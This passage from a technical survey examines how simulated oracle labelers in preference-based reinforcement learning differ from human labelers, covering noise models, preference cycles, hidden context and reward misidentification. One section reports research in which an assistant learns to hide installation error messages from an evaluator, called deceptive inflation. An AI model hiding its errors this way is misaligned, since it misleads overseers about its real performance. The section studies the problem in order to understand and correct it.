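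The prediction now stays between 0.05 and 0.95. Half of all random answers are right by chance, so this is equivalent to assuming that the labeler flips 5% of its answers. If the model predicts a difference of 5, the loss on a flipped label falls from 5.0 to 2.9. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a label affects the model's update, falls from 0.99 to 0.11.

The oracle that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 made no errors. They say that its preferences "exactly reflect reward in the underlying task", and the 10% appears only in the model they fitted to the answers. Their results with the oracle therefore don't measure how well the method copes with wrong labels. Later papers sometimes misreport this, as when Metz and colleagues write that Christiano's group simulated human error by switching 10% of the preference labels.

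Citing the 2017 work, Lee and colleagues softened the labels instead of the predictions, so that (1, 0) became (0.95, 0.05). This gave only marginal gains when they tried it on a walking robot with 500 questions and a labeler that flipped answers. That may be because softening a flipped label barely reduces its effect on training. If the model predicts a difference of 5, the slope of the loss falls only from 0.99 to 0.94. The original adjustment reduces the slope to about a ninth of its value, so this test provides little evidence about how well the original works.

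### What B-Pref found

B-Pref compares the oracle with five labelers, each of which has one fault:

- Stoc chooses at random with $\beta = 1$.
- Mistake flips 10% of its answers.
- Myopic discounts early steps with $\gamma = 0.9$.
- Equal calls ties below the moving threshold.
- Skip discards questions below the moving threshold.

Lee and colleagues tested them on two simulated walking tasks (Walker and Quadruped) and two robot arm tasks (pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole). They allowed up to 2,000 questions on the walking tasks and 20,000 on the arm tasks. They scored the walking agents relative to one trained on the true reward, and the arm agents by how often they succeeded. Each result averages the middle half of ten runs, so that a few very good or bad runs don't dominate.

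Lee and colleagues compared two learning methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is their version of the 2017 method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE, which members of the same group had published earlier in 2021, reuses all of the agent's past experience and recalculates the rewards for that experience whenever the reward model changes. It also starts with an exploration phase that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first questions show varied behavior. To make the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO this phase too.

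PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most tests, with the largest gains on the arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from the oracle, Equal and Skip labelers, but both often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which can prefer the worse segment at random.

On Quadruped, the harder walking task, the Equal and Skip labelers were more useful than the oracle. The oracle labels even nearly equal pairs as clear wins, so the reward model learns to predict clearly different rewards for them. Equal labels such pairs as ties, which avoids this problem and may explain its result.

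The experiment doesn't establish which kind of error is worst, because Lee and colleagues did not match the number of wrong labels across labelers. Mistake gives the wrong answer 10% of the time by design, while Stoc's error rate depends on how close the two options are in reward. Stoc is wrong less than 1% of the time when the rewards differ by 5, and 38% of the time when they differ by 0.5. The main comparison also used questions selected because several reward models disagreed on them, and these may well have included many close pairs.

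On Quadruped, choosing uncertain pairs drew more ties from the Equal labeler than choosing pairs at random, yet the agent ended up with a higher return.

### A hundred annotators with one goal

B-Pref changes one fault at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) combined four of the five faults. For each task, it simulated 100 annotators, each with randomly drawn settings for these faults, and every annotator was equally likely to answer a given question.

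| Setting | Value in the B-Pref labeler with that fault | Range in Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$, consistency of choice | 1 | 1, 5 or infinite |
| $\gamma$, weight of early steps | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 |
| $\epsilon$, rate of flips | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Tie threshold | A tenth of the agent's average segment return | 0 to 0.2 |
| Skip threshold | A tenth of the agent's average segment return | Not used |

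When $\beta$ is finite, making an annotator short-sighted also makes its choices more random, even on pairs where the order of the rewards makes no difference. If one segment earns 0.1 more than another at each of 50 steps, the total difference is 5, and an annotator with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting picks the better segment 99% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the weights on the steps add up to 5 instead of 50, so the difference in scores shrinks to 0.5 and the annotator is right only 62% of the time.

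Xue and colleagues describe annotators with a small $\gamma$ as weighting immediate rewards more and long-term return less. But they use the formula from B-Pref, so these annotators give the most weight to the end of the clip.

#### Keeping the reward model steady

Wrong and contradictory labels make the learned reward fluctuate during training, and the agent then chases a moving target. To prevent this, Xue and colleagues limited how much the reward model could make of any state and action. Their model has two parts. An encoder turns the state and action into a normal distribution over a short list of numbers, $z$, and a decoder turns a random draw from that distribution into a reward. Training minimizes

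$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid s,a)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution that stays fixed throughout training. If the encoder gave every input that same distribution, the penalty would be zero, but $z$ would carry no information about the input. The penalty is an upper limit on how much information $z$ carries, so the model has a reason to keep only distinctions that help to predict many labels.

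Xue and colleagues set $\phi$ to 100, a heavy penalty. For a single number with variance 1 and mean $m$, the divergence is $m^2/2$, so a mean of only 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss. Giving both labels equal probability results in a loss of 0.69 per label. They found it counterintuitive that such a strong constraint helped. On Cheetah, a running task, the return rose from about 200 to 400 and then to nearly 600 as they raised $\phi$ from 1 to 10 to 100. The learned rewards also fell within a narrower range.

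They trained several such models and combined their rewards, giving more weight to models with a larger divergence:

$$G_i(s,a) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{KL}_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{KL}_j)} .$$

If three models have divergences of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, their weights are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The weighting assumes that a model with no useful information about an input will stay close to the standard normal distribution. But a large divergence shows only that a model treats the input as distinctive, which a model that has memorized a wrong label could also do. On Walker, this weighting gave steadier training than a plain average, and a single model did clearly worse than the group.

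#### Results against the perfect oracle

Xue and colleagues compared PEBBLE with and without their method, using five runs per task. On Walker, plain PEBBLE reached a return of about 1,000 with the oracle and roughly half that with the 100 annotators. With the new method, the annotators' labels worked almost as well as the oracle's. On Cheetah, a small gap remained. On Quadruped, plain PEBBLE failed to learn a workable policy from the annotators, while the new method came close to the best possible result. The new method also recovered most of the lost performance on two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and hammering, and part of it on the sweeping task.

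Xue and colleagues varied the number of annotators on Cheetah. With one annotator, both methods did worse than with the oracle. The new method had an obvious advantage with ten annotators and a larger one with 100. They conclude that the new method suits diverse preferences, but a single annotator drawn at random may flip anything from 0 to 20% of its answers, so the one-annotator result depends heavily on which annotator was drawn. Repeating the test with many different single annotators would separate the effect of diversity from luck.

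#### How diverse the annotators are

The tie threshold probably made very little difference on Walker. A good agent's return is near 1,000 over 1,000 steps, or about 50 per 50-step segment. The B-Pref rule would therefore set the threshold at 5, but the largest threshold in the study was 0.2. If segment returns were spread evenly between 0 and 50, an annotator with an average threshold of 0.1 would call a tie on about 0.4% of pairs. Ties would be more common early in training, when most segments have returns near zero, or late, when most are nearly perfect.

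All 100 annotators also judge by the same true reward, so they agree about what the robot should do. They differ in how careless, erratic and short-sighted they are. Only short-sightedness produces systematic disagreement. An annotator with $\gamma = 0.8$ tends to prefer (0, 0, 2) to (3, 0, 0), while one with $\gamma = 1$ tends to prefer the reverse. Xue and colleagues mention crowds whose answers may be "even adversarial", but the simulated annotators flip at most 20% of their answers, so none of them is mostly adversarial.

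The reward model gets no information about which annotator gave which answer, so training it on the crowd's answers is close to training it on those of a single labeler who flips 10% of them and whose consistency and short-sightedness change from question to question. A real crowd might include people who want a robot to run fast and others who want it to run smoothly. More answers would not settle that disagreement, because no single reward would be right for everyone. The experiments show that the method can recover one shared goal from unreliable answers, which is a different problem from learning several goals.

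### Adding noise to the reward

Metz and colleagues introduce the error one step earlier, by adding random noise to each segment's return before computing the preference. The noise comes from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is $\beta$ times the range of returns in the dataset, cut off so that every noisy return stays within that range. A higher $\beta$ means more noise, the opposite of its effect in B-Pref.

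Suppose returns run from 0 to 100 and $\beta = 0.1$, so the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The labeler will rank segments with returns of 50 and 52 in the wrong order about 44% of the time, but segments with returns of 35 and 65 only about 2% of the time. This resembles random choice with a finite temperature, except that the noise adjusts to the scale of the task. At $\beta = 3$, the highest level tested, the noise is so large that the label for any pair is nearly a coin toss.

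Metz and colleagues also leave out pairs whose returns differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation of returns, which removes the pairs that noise would flip most often. They acknowledge that their scheme may underestimate human error, since people also click the wrong button or misunderstand the task. They had also tried labels based on an expert's value estimates, and inaccuracies in those estimates introduced some noise even when no errors were added deliberately.

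Adding noise to the reward lets researchers compare different kinds of feedback at similar levels of error. Metz and colleagues tested six:

- ratings of a segment from 1 to 10;
- comparisons of two segments;
- demonstrations by an expert agent;
- corrections, which pair a segment with a better one by an expert;
- descriptions, which give the average reward of a group of similar states and actions;
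- comparisons of two such groups.

For demonstrations they added noise to the states and actions themselves, so equal noise levels are only roughly comparable.

As noise increased, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward. Descriptions lost less, as did demonstrations, though the correlation for demonstrations was low to begin with. Agents trained on these rewards often did surprisingly well even when the reward model was much less accurate. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially with corrections, and noise improved the results from descriptions on the Swimmer task. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the reward model from relying too much on small differences between similar segments. They used only three runs per noise level, so some of these improvements may be due to chance.

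### Which labels are wrong

Most work on robust learning flips labels at a fixed rate, which makes the difficulty easy to set. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) flipped 20, 30 or 40% of an oracle's labels on three robot-arm tasks. The method trains three reward models at once. Each model passes the 60% of labels on which its loss is smallest to another model for training, on the assumption that a label with a small loss is probably correct. The agent also imitates one to three expert demonstrations.

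With 40% of labels flipped, the method succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. On the button task, PEBBLE alone failed completely. Adding the three-model selection raised the success rate to about 40%, and also adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. On the hammer task, the selection increased the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%. The method partly depends on knowing how unreliable the labeler is. Huang and colleagues say that the share of labels kept should ideally match the share that is correct, and the 60% they kept exactly matches the hardest condition.

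Selecting labels by their loss works best when wrong labels stand out. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tests errors that depend on the pair being labeled. The experiments kept the share of wrong labels fixed and varied which pairs received them. They trained agents with RIME, a 2024 method that filters out or reverses labels that conflict strongly with the reward model's predictions. The table gives the average final return over five runs.

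| Task | Pairs with wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Random pairs | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker | Mostly similar segments | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
| Walker | Pairs the reward model is least sure of | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| HalfCheetah | Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah | Mostly similar segments | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
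| HalfCheetah | Pairs the reward model is least sure of | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |

The runs varied widely, with standard deviations often above 100, so the smaller differences mean little. The drop on HalfCheetah was much larger than this variation. When the wrong labels fell on the pairs where the reward model's predictions were least certain, the return fell to 182 at a 30% error rate and to almost nothing at 40%.

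A half-trained reward model may score two segments about equally even when their true returns differ a good deal, so a wrong label on such a pair can do more damage than one on a pair that is truly close. In this condition the labeler also always prefers the worse segment, and the reward model has no firm prediction that would expose the error. A labeler whose only fault is a finite temperature is wrong at most half the time on any pair, so over many answers it favors either the better segment or neither.

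Methods without a filter often did as well as RIME or better. Across error types and noise levels, RIME did not come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Flips designed to get past RIME's filter were not always more harmful than random flips. They were more harmful at every noise level on HalfCheetah, but on Walker, RIME reached a return of 822 with 20% of these flips, compared with 633 with random ones.

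The same study also used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to label pairs of images from a pole-balancing task. The smallest model disagreed with the true reward on 45.8% of the labels, barely better than guessing. The agent trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, while an agent trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate reached −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of similar images, where a wrong label does little harm.

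## What must be true for oracle results to carry over to people

When a method learns well from an oracle's labels, researchers usually expect it to learn well from people's labels too. This expectation depends on six assumptions:

1. A person's preferences come from one fixed reward.
2. The person judges a clip only by what happens inside it.
3. The person can see everything the reward depends on.
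4. The person's mistakes have nothing to do with what the clips show, how tired the person is or how far training has progressed.
5. The formula that the learner assumes is the one that produces the labels.
6. An agent that scores well on the true reward does so because the method made good use of the labels.

### One fixed reward

A reward function puts all behavior in a single order, so anyone who prefers clip A to clip B and clip B to clip C must also prefer A to C. Psychologists reported as early as 1969 that individuals sometimes break this rule. A group can break it even if none of its members do. Suppose three people rank three clips:

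| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, which no reward function can reproduce because A's reward would have to be both higher and lower than C's.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that if a researcher fits the Bradley–Terry model anyway, the result depends on which pairs people labeled. If they labeled only A against B and B against C, the model puts the odds at 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, and therefore at 4 to 1 for A over C. It predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) says that reward models with several scores have the same limitation if they combine the scores into one number to choose a winner.

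Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, a reward function can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They also proved that with three or more labelers, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of options grows. This second result assumes that people's rankings are random, with better options more likely, but not certain, to rank high. People who all want a robot to walk may agree much more than this assumption implies. A single cycle among thousands of clips might also involve only clips of nearly equal quality, and it would not necessarily change what the agent learns.

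Disagreement can also distort the learned reward without any cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler is. They proved that with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60% of people rank the clips A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

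| Clip | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The learned reward ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to either alternative. If C had never appeared, A would rank first.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more reassuring result, that the learned reward follows the majority when a single evaluator labels each pair. Each pair then has one recorded winner, and a clip that wins all its comparisons also has the highest Borda count. But the recorded winner is the choice of the one evaluator who labeled the pair, and that evaluator may belong to a minority.

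In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) simulated three groups whose combined preferences among three options formed a cycle. An agent trained with a reward model typically settled on one option, which left most of the simulated population preferring another. Their own method, SPO, replaces the reward model by rewarding each run according to the share of the agent's other recent runs that it beats. SPO learned almost exactly the mixture of options that no alternative beats more than half the time.

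Other researchers replace the reward with a general preference model, which takes two options together and predicts which one people prefer. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, trained such a model and a Bradley–Terry reward model on the same comparisons of chatbot answers. On reasoning questions, the preference model picked the better answer 80.7% of the time, against 74.2% for the reward model. When both started from a larger language model, the figures were 94.8% and 87.8%. On other questions, the two did about equally well. These results don't show that the preferences were cyclic, because a model that reads two solutions side by side may find it easier to spot a mistake in one of them.

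A single reward is a reasonable approximation for many robotics tasks. If everyone wants the same thing and people differ only by independent random errors of the same kind, a better clip is more likely than a worse one to be preferred over any other given clip, so the Borda count ranks the clips correctly. Oracle experiments provide evidence only about this case.

### Only what happens inside the clip

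In a driving task, the reward at each step might be the car's speed in meters per second, with a penalty of 1,000 for a crash. One clip shows the car heading for a stopped truck at full speed and ends just before the impact. In the other clip, the car brakes.

| Clip | Rewards, step by step | Segment return |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
| Brakes | 30, 24, 18, 12, 6 | 90 |

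The reward oracle ranks the car that is about to crash higher, because the penalty comes after the clip ends. Almost anyone would prefer the other car.

The oracle's answer need not do harm. If other clips show crashes, the reward model can learn the penalty from those, and the agent then learns to brake because reinforcement learning accounts for later rewards. The person's answer could mislead the learner, which assumes that the preferred clip contains more reward. It could learn that driving fast toward a truck is bad, which would give the agent a useful early warning. It could also learn that driving slowly is good, and then the agent would crawl along an empty road. The reward oracle doesn't produce such labels, so a test with the oracle can't show which of the two a method tends to learn.

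People seem to consider more than what happens in the clip when they judge it. Human labelers in the 2017 Enduro experiment gave credit for approaching other cars, and Metz and colleagues cite studies in which people rated behavior relative to their expectations.

The reward oracle scores each step of a clip separately and adds up the scores, but a person may also judge a step by what came before it. Swamy and colleagues simulated a labeler that preferred runs with more total reward, provided that the last quarter of the run earned no more than a fixed cap. An agent that spread its reward evenly could earn at most four times the cap. An agent trained with SPO consistently exceeded that limit by collecting most of its reward early. An agent trained with a reward model, which scored each step without regard to earlier ones, often struggled to exceed it.

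Longer clips reduce the problem because they show the crash, but people need more time to judge them. Oracle results are also more likely to carry over to people on tasks where the reward follows immediately from what is visible, such as running speed on open ground, than on tasks where an action's reward comes much later.

### Everything the reward depends on

The reward oracle has access to the full state of the task, while a person usually sees a video or some text. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty from their robotics tasks for this reason. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when the reward depends on something the evaluator can't see.

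Their evaluator sees observations $o$ and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which sequence of states $s$ lies behind them. The evaluator then compares expected returns under that belief:

$$P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,\big[\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}\,G(s) - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o')}\,G(s)\big]\big)},$$

where $G(s)$ is the true return. This is the Bradley–Terry model with beliefs in place of facts, so the evaluator is otherwise as reliable as the usual simulated labeler.

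In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. The evaluator reads the log. Suppose a failed installation has a return of −4 if the error is visible and −5 if the assistant hides it, and making no attempt has a return of 0. A log that doesn't mention the installation could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure has a 20% chance values that log at −1, so they prefer it to the log with the visible error, and the assistant learns to hide its errors. The evaluator would prefer the visible error only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%. The reward oracle has access to the hidden error, so it would rank the two failures correctly.

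Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this for cases where the state fully determines the observations. If the feedback favors a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the favored policy must do at least one of two things:

- *Deceptive inflation:* it looks better to the evaluator and increases the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates its return.
- *Overjustification:* it gives up true return and reduces the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it.

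An assistant overjustifies its work if it produces a long log the user doesn't want, just to prove that an installation succeeded. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving the advisor no time to discuss the next steps.

A learner that is given what the evaluator sees and believes can correct for some of this. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four settings of their two software examples. A standard learner never found the optimal behavior, while one given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four settings. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the evaluator's answers did not fully determine the return.

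This ambiguity can remain even with unlimited answers. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, and the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. If the evaluator's answers imply an average return of 5, the return could be 5 in both cases, or 0 without suppression and 10 with it. A learner that infers the second pair will suppress errors even with a perfect model of the evaluator. Lang and colleagues proved that a return function $\tilde G$ fits all the answers if and only if $\tilde G = G + G' + c$, where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is any return function that some reward could produce and whose expected value under the evaluator's beliefs is zero for every possible observation.

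Nobody knows a person's beliefs about every possible state. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what people believe about the few features that affect the reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops formal models of such beliefs.

Oracle results carry over to people more reliably when the reward depends only on things a person can see. In a simulated robot task, researchers can ensure this by removing reward terms that depend on anything hidden. This is much harder to do for an assistant that runs commands in the background and leaves thousands of lines of logs.

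### Errors that depend on the question

Most simulated labelers make mistakes at a fixed rate or at a rate that depends only on the difference in return. A person's mistakes can depend on many other things. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of preferences that vary with the day of the week, which the reward model doesn't take as an input.

Fatigue would spread errors unevenly. Suppose a labeler's error rate climbs steadily from 5% to 25% over a session. It averages 15% overall, but 7.5% in the first quarter and 22.5% in the last. If the agent trains during the session, the labeler compares clumsy behavior early on and skilled behavior later. Most mistakes then fall on the later comparisons, which the agent needs for its final improvements and which may also be the hardest to judge. A program that flips 15% of its answers throughout makes as many mistakes but spreads them evenly.

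People may also give wrong answers on purpose. In the Borda count example, the learned reward put B first although 60% of people preferred A. If those people falsely ranked the clips A, C, B, B's sum would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would come first with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labelers have this incentive whenever a system combines their answers into one reward. The simulated labelers described so far have no stake in the outcome.

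It isn't clear whether such errors make learning from people harder or easier than the simulations suggest. On HalfCheetah, errors on the pairs where the reward model was least certain did much more damage than the same number of random flips, but on pole balancing, the vision-language model's errors did much less. Metz and colleagues call their own noise a simple assumption and recommend fitting it to measurements from human experiments.

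Noisy simulations are safer evidence of a method's weaknesses than of its robustness. A method that fails when 10% of labels are flipped at random will probably struggle with people, who make random slips as well as other mistakes. But even one that tolerates 40% random flips may fail with fewer errors if they are all biased in the same direction.

### The same formula on both sides

In a simulation, the researcher chooses both the formula that produces the labels and the formula that the learner assumes. The two are often the same, or nearly so, which helps the learner. Skalse and colleagues proved that if answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the learner knows it, unlimited answers determine the return of every run up to a constant. Lang and colleagues explain that this works because each difference in return gives a different probability, so the learner can work backward from the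 probabilities to the differences. With $\beta = 1$, for example, a labeler who picks one run over another 73% of the time must see a difference of 1 in their returns.

Inferring rewards from a person's preferences gives wrong results if the person doesn't judge clips by the formula the learner assumes. Suppose good steps are worth 2, bad steps are worth 0, and a person judges a clip by its best step. The person considers (2, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 0) equally good, and prefers both to (0, 0, 0). These answers are consistent with one another, but a learner that assumes people add up rewards can't find step rewards that fit them all. Under that assumption, the tie implies that good and bad steps are worth the same, while the other answers imply that good steps are worth more. More answers from this person would only repeat the contradiction. A reward oracle always adds up rewards, so testing a method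 with one can't show that the method depends on this assumption.

The match between the simulated labeler and the learner favors some methods over others. Swamy and colleagues describe labels computed from the true reward as "tailor-made" for reward models, though SPO did as well as the reward model or better on those labels. When they flipped labels at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because a reward model averages over many noisy answers. SPO did better when preferences formed a cycle or depended on earlier events, so which method performed best depended on the simulated labeler. The learner's settings can also match the labeler. Huang and colleagues, for example, kept 60% of the labels in a test where exactly 60% were correct.

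An oracle need not match people perfectly for its results to carry over. Lang and colleagues proved that if an evaluator's answers leave no ambiguity, a small error in the learner's model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. It therefore matters how far people depart from the usual formulas, but preference labels alone can't show this. Someone who picks A over B may want A, or may want B and have chosen badly. Lang and colleagues note that a learner can't infer both what people want and how they choose without further assumptions.

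Researchers can at least check how much a method depends on using the same formula to generate and fit labels by generating them with one formula and fitting them with another. B-Pref's short-sighted labeler provides a mild version of this check, because it gives more weight to late steps while the learner weights all steps equally.

### High scores without useful labels

Researchers usually judge a preference method by its agent's score on the true reward. On some tasks, an agent can score well without any information about the reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested 17 tasks from D4RL, a popular benchmark for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded behavior. They replaced every reward in the recordings with zero, or with the average reward of the whole dataset, and trained agents as usual. These are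 some of the scores, averaged over three runs:

| Task and source of the recordings | True reward | Average reward at every step | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-skilled agent | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper, random agent | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-skilled agent | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, expert agent | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
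| Medium-sized maze, trips to random places | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

For each of the 17 tasks, Shin and colleagues measured how far the best score achieved without the true reward fell below the score achieved with it. They expressed this shortfall as a share of the gap between the true reward's score and the worst alternative's score. It was at least 20% on only five tasks.

The learning algorithm explains much of this. Advantage Weighted Regression imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. With zero reward everywhere, all actions get equal weight and the algorithm copies the recordings, which is enough if a competent agent made them. The Hopper result with random recordings probably has another cause. An episode ends when the robot falls, so with a constant positive reward, the robot collects more the longer it stays upright.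 Adding 2 to every reward in the corridor has the same effect.

A preference method could learn nothing from its labels and still perform as well on most of these tasks as one trained on the true reward. *D5RL* (2024), which introduces a newer benchmark, also criticizes D4RL's tasks as increasingly saturated. Agents that learn by acting can also do well without an informative reward. Shin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reward of +1 or −1 at every step was often enough on standard tasks.

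Testing an uninformative reward alongside the learned one shows whether a good score depends on the labels. In the medium-sized maze, uninformative rewards scored only 30.5 and 34.5. Shin and colleagues also asked six people to label clips from this maze, and the best version of their method scored 122.6 with these labels, against 134.6 with the true reward. Six people are a small sample, but the agent must have learned where to go from their labels.

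A researcher could instead compare the learned reward directly with the true one, without evaluating an agent. Metz and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards on separate validation data and found that it was only weakly related to how well the agents performed. On Ant, the correlation was high but the agent did poorly. On Humanoid, agents came close to expert performance although the correlation was low, especially when the reward was learned from demonstrations.

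One reason is that very different rewards can lead to the same behavior. In the corridor, the true reward is −1 for every action. A learned reward of 0 for a step toward the goal, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step away would look nothing like the true reward, but an agent trained on it would still walk straight to the goal. A reward model can also be accurate on the validation data but badly wrong about behavior that the agent discovers later.

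### Correct labels and a failing agent

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied cases of this second kind. Causal confusion here means that the reward model relies on something that accompanies a high reward instead of what causes it.

They trained an expert on the true reward and recorded 324 runs in which it took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. They labeled all 52,326 pairs of runs by true return and fitted a reward model. Then they tested the model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs and trained a new agent on the learned reward. The tasks were moving a robot arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

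| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned reward's score for its own agent | Learned reward's score for the true-reward agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that, on each task, the agent trained on the learned reward collected more of that reward than the successful agent did. It had learned to optimize the reward it was given, so a failure to learn can't explain the results.

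In nearly all the feeding runs, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon passes it. It should have used the absolute distance, which then starts to grow again. The two measures agree while the spoon is in front of the face, so the mistake did not show up in the test pairs. The new agent moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head. On Reacher, fast rotation was slightly more common in states with high reward, and the agent folded its arm and spun.

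Tien and colleagues then looked for conditions that made this better or worse:

- Removing inputs that had no bearing on the reward, such as the joint speeds on Reacher, greatly improved the Reacher agent.
- When the reward model had no information about the food, the feeding agent succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when it had all the relevant information. An agent with the same limited view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the view was good enough for acting but not for learning the reward.
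- The itch-scratching agent did much better once the inputs included a signal for whether the robot had just scratched correctly. More data, a larger network and removing irrelevant inputs had not been enough.

They also tried four of B-Pref's faulty labelers. The random chooser with $\beta = 1$ mislabeled less than 3% of pairs in the datasets they checked, yet its labels led to far worse agents than the oracle's. Test accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because the reward model scored at least as high on test pairs as it did with the oracle. On the feeding task, compared with the reward learned from the oracle, the reward learned from the random chooser was closer to the true reward on runs like the labeled ones but further from it on runs that agents produced during training.

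These failures do not always occur. On HalfCheetah, where the reward depends mostly on forward speed, the learned reward roughly matched the true one when the dataset was large enough. Tien and colleagues also collected all their labels before training the agent, whereas in the 2017 training loop the spinning arm would appear in new comparisons and the labeler could rate it lower. Tien and colleagues suggest that asking new questions during training may help, but their test of this was preliminary.

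### Which conclusions survive

A method's failure with perfect labels is usually better evidence of how it will perform with human labels than its success is. If a reward model goes wrong with 52,326 correct labels, replacing some of them with human mistakes is unlikely to fix it. But people's labels can work better when they contain information that the oracle's lack, as they did on Enduro. An oracle failure therefore counts against a method only if the oracle's labels were informative enough to learn from.

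Limits on what comparisons can reveal, such as the unknown constant in the corridor, hold for people as well as for programs.

Comparisons between methods are less reliable, as the changing results for SPO and the reward model show. They are more likely to hold with people if the same method performs best under several kinds of simulated labeler, including some that violate the assumptions behind that method's formula.

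## Oracle labels compared with human labels

Training agents on both kinds of label for the same tasks directly tests whether oracle results carry over to people. Few studies have done this, and their results conflict on which labels are better. Much of the conflict comes from differences in who gave the labels, what instructions they received and which reward models were fitted.

### The first comparison

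Christiano and colleagues asked human labelers 700 questions on each of eight robotics tasks and 5,500 on each of seven Atari games. They compared agents trained on the answers with agents trained on oracle labels, scoring both on the true reward.

On the robotics tasks, human labels were usually only slightly less effective than oracle labels. They ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, so at worst the 700 human labels were as useful as about 350 oracle labels. On most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse. They often did about as well as 3,300 oracle labels, which is 40% fewer than the number of human labels used.

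Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelers made mistakes, that contractors on the same run judged differently, and that they worked at uneven rates. Labeling at an uneven rate, which an oracle avoids, does harm even if every answer is right. If a contractor answers 500 questions in one sitting and none for the next few hours, many labels cover one brief stage of the agent's learning and few cover the next.

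Each human result comes from a single run, so "half as efficient" is only a rough estimate. One of the researchers did the labeling for two of the robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short.

### Ant, Enduro and Qbert

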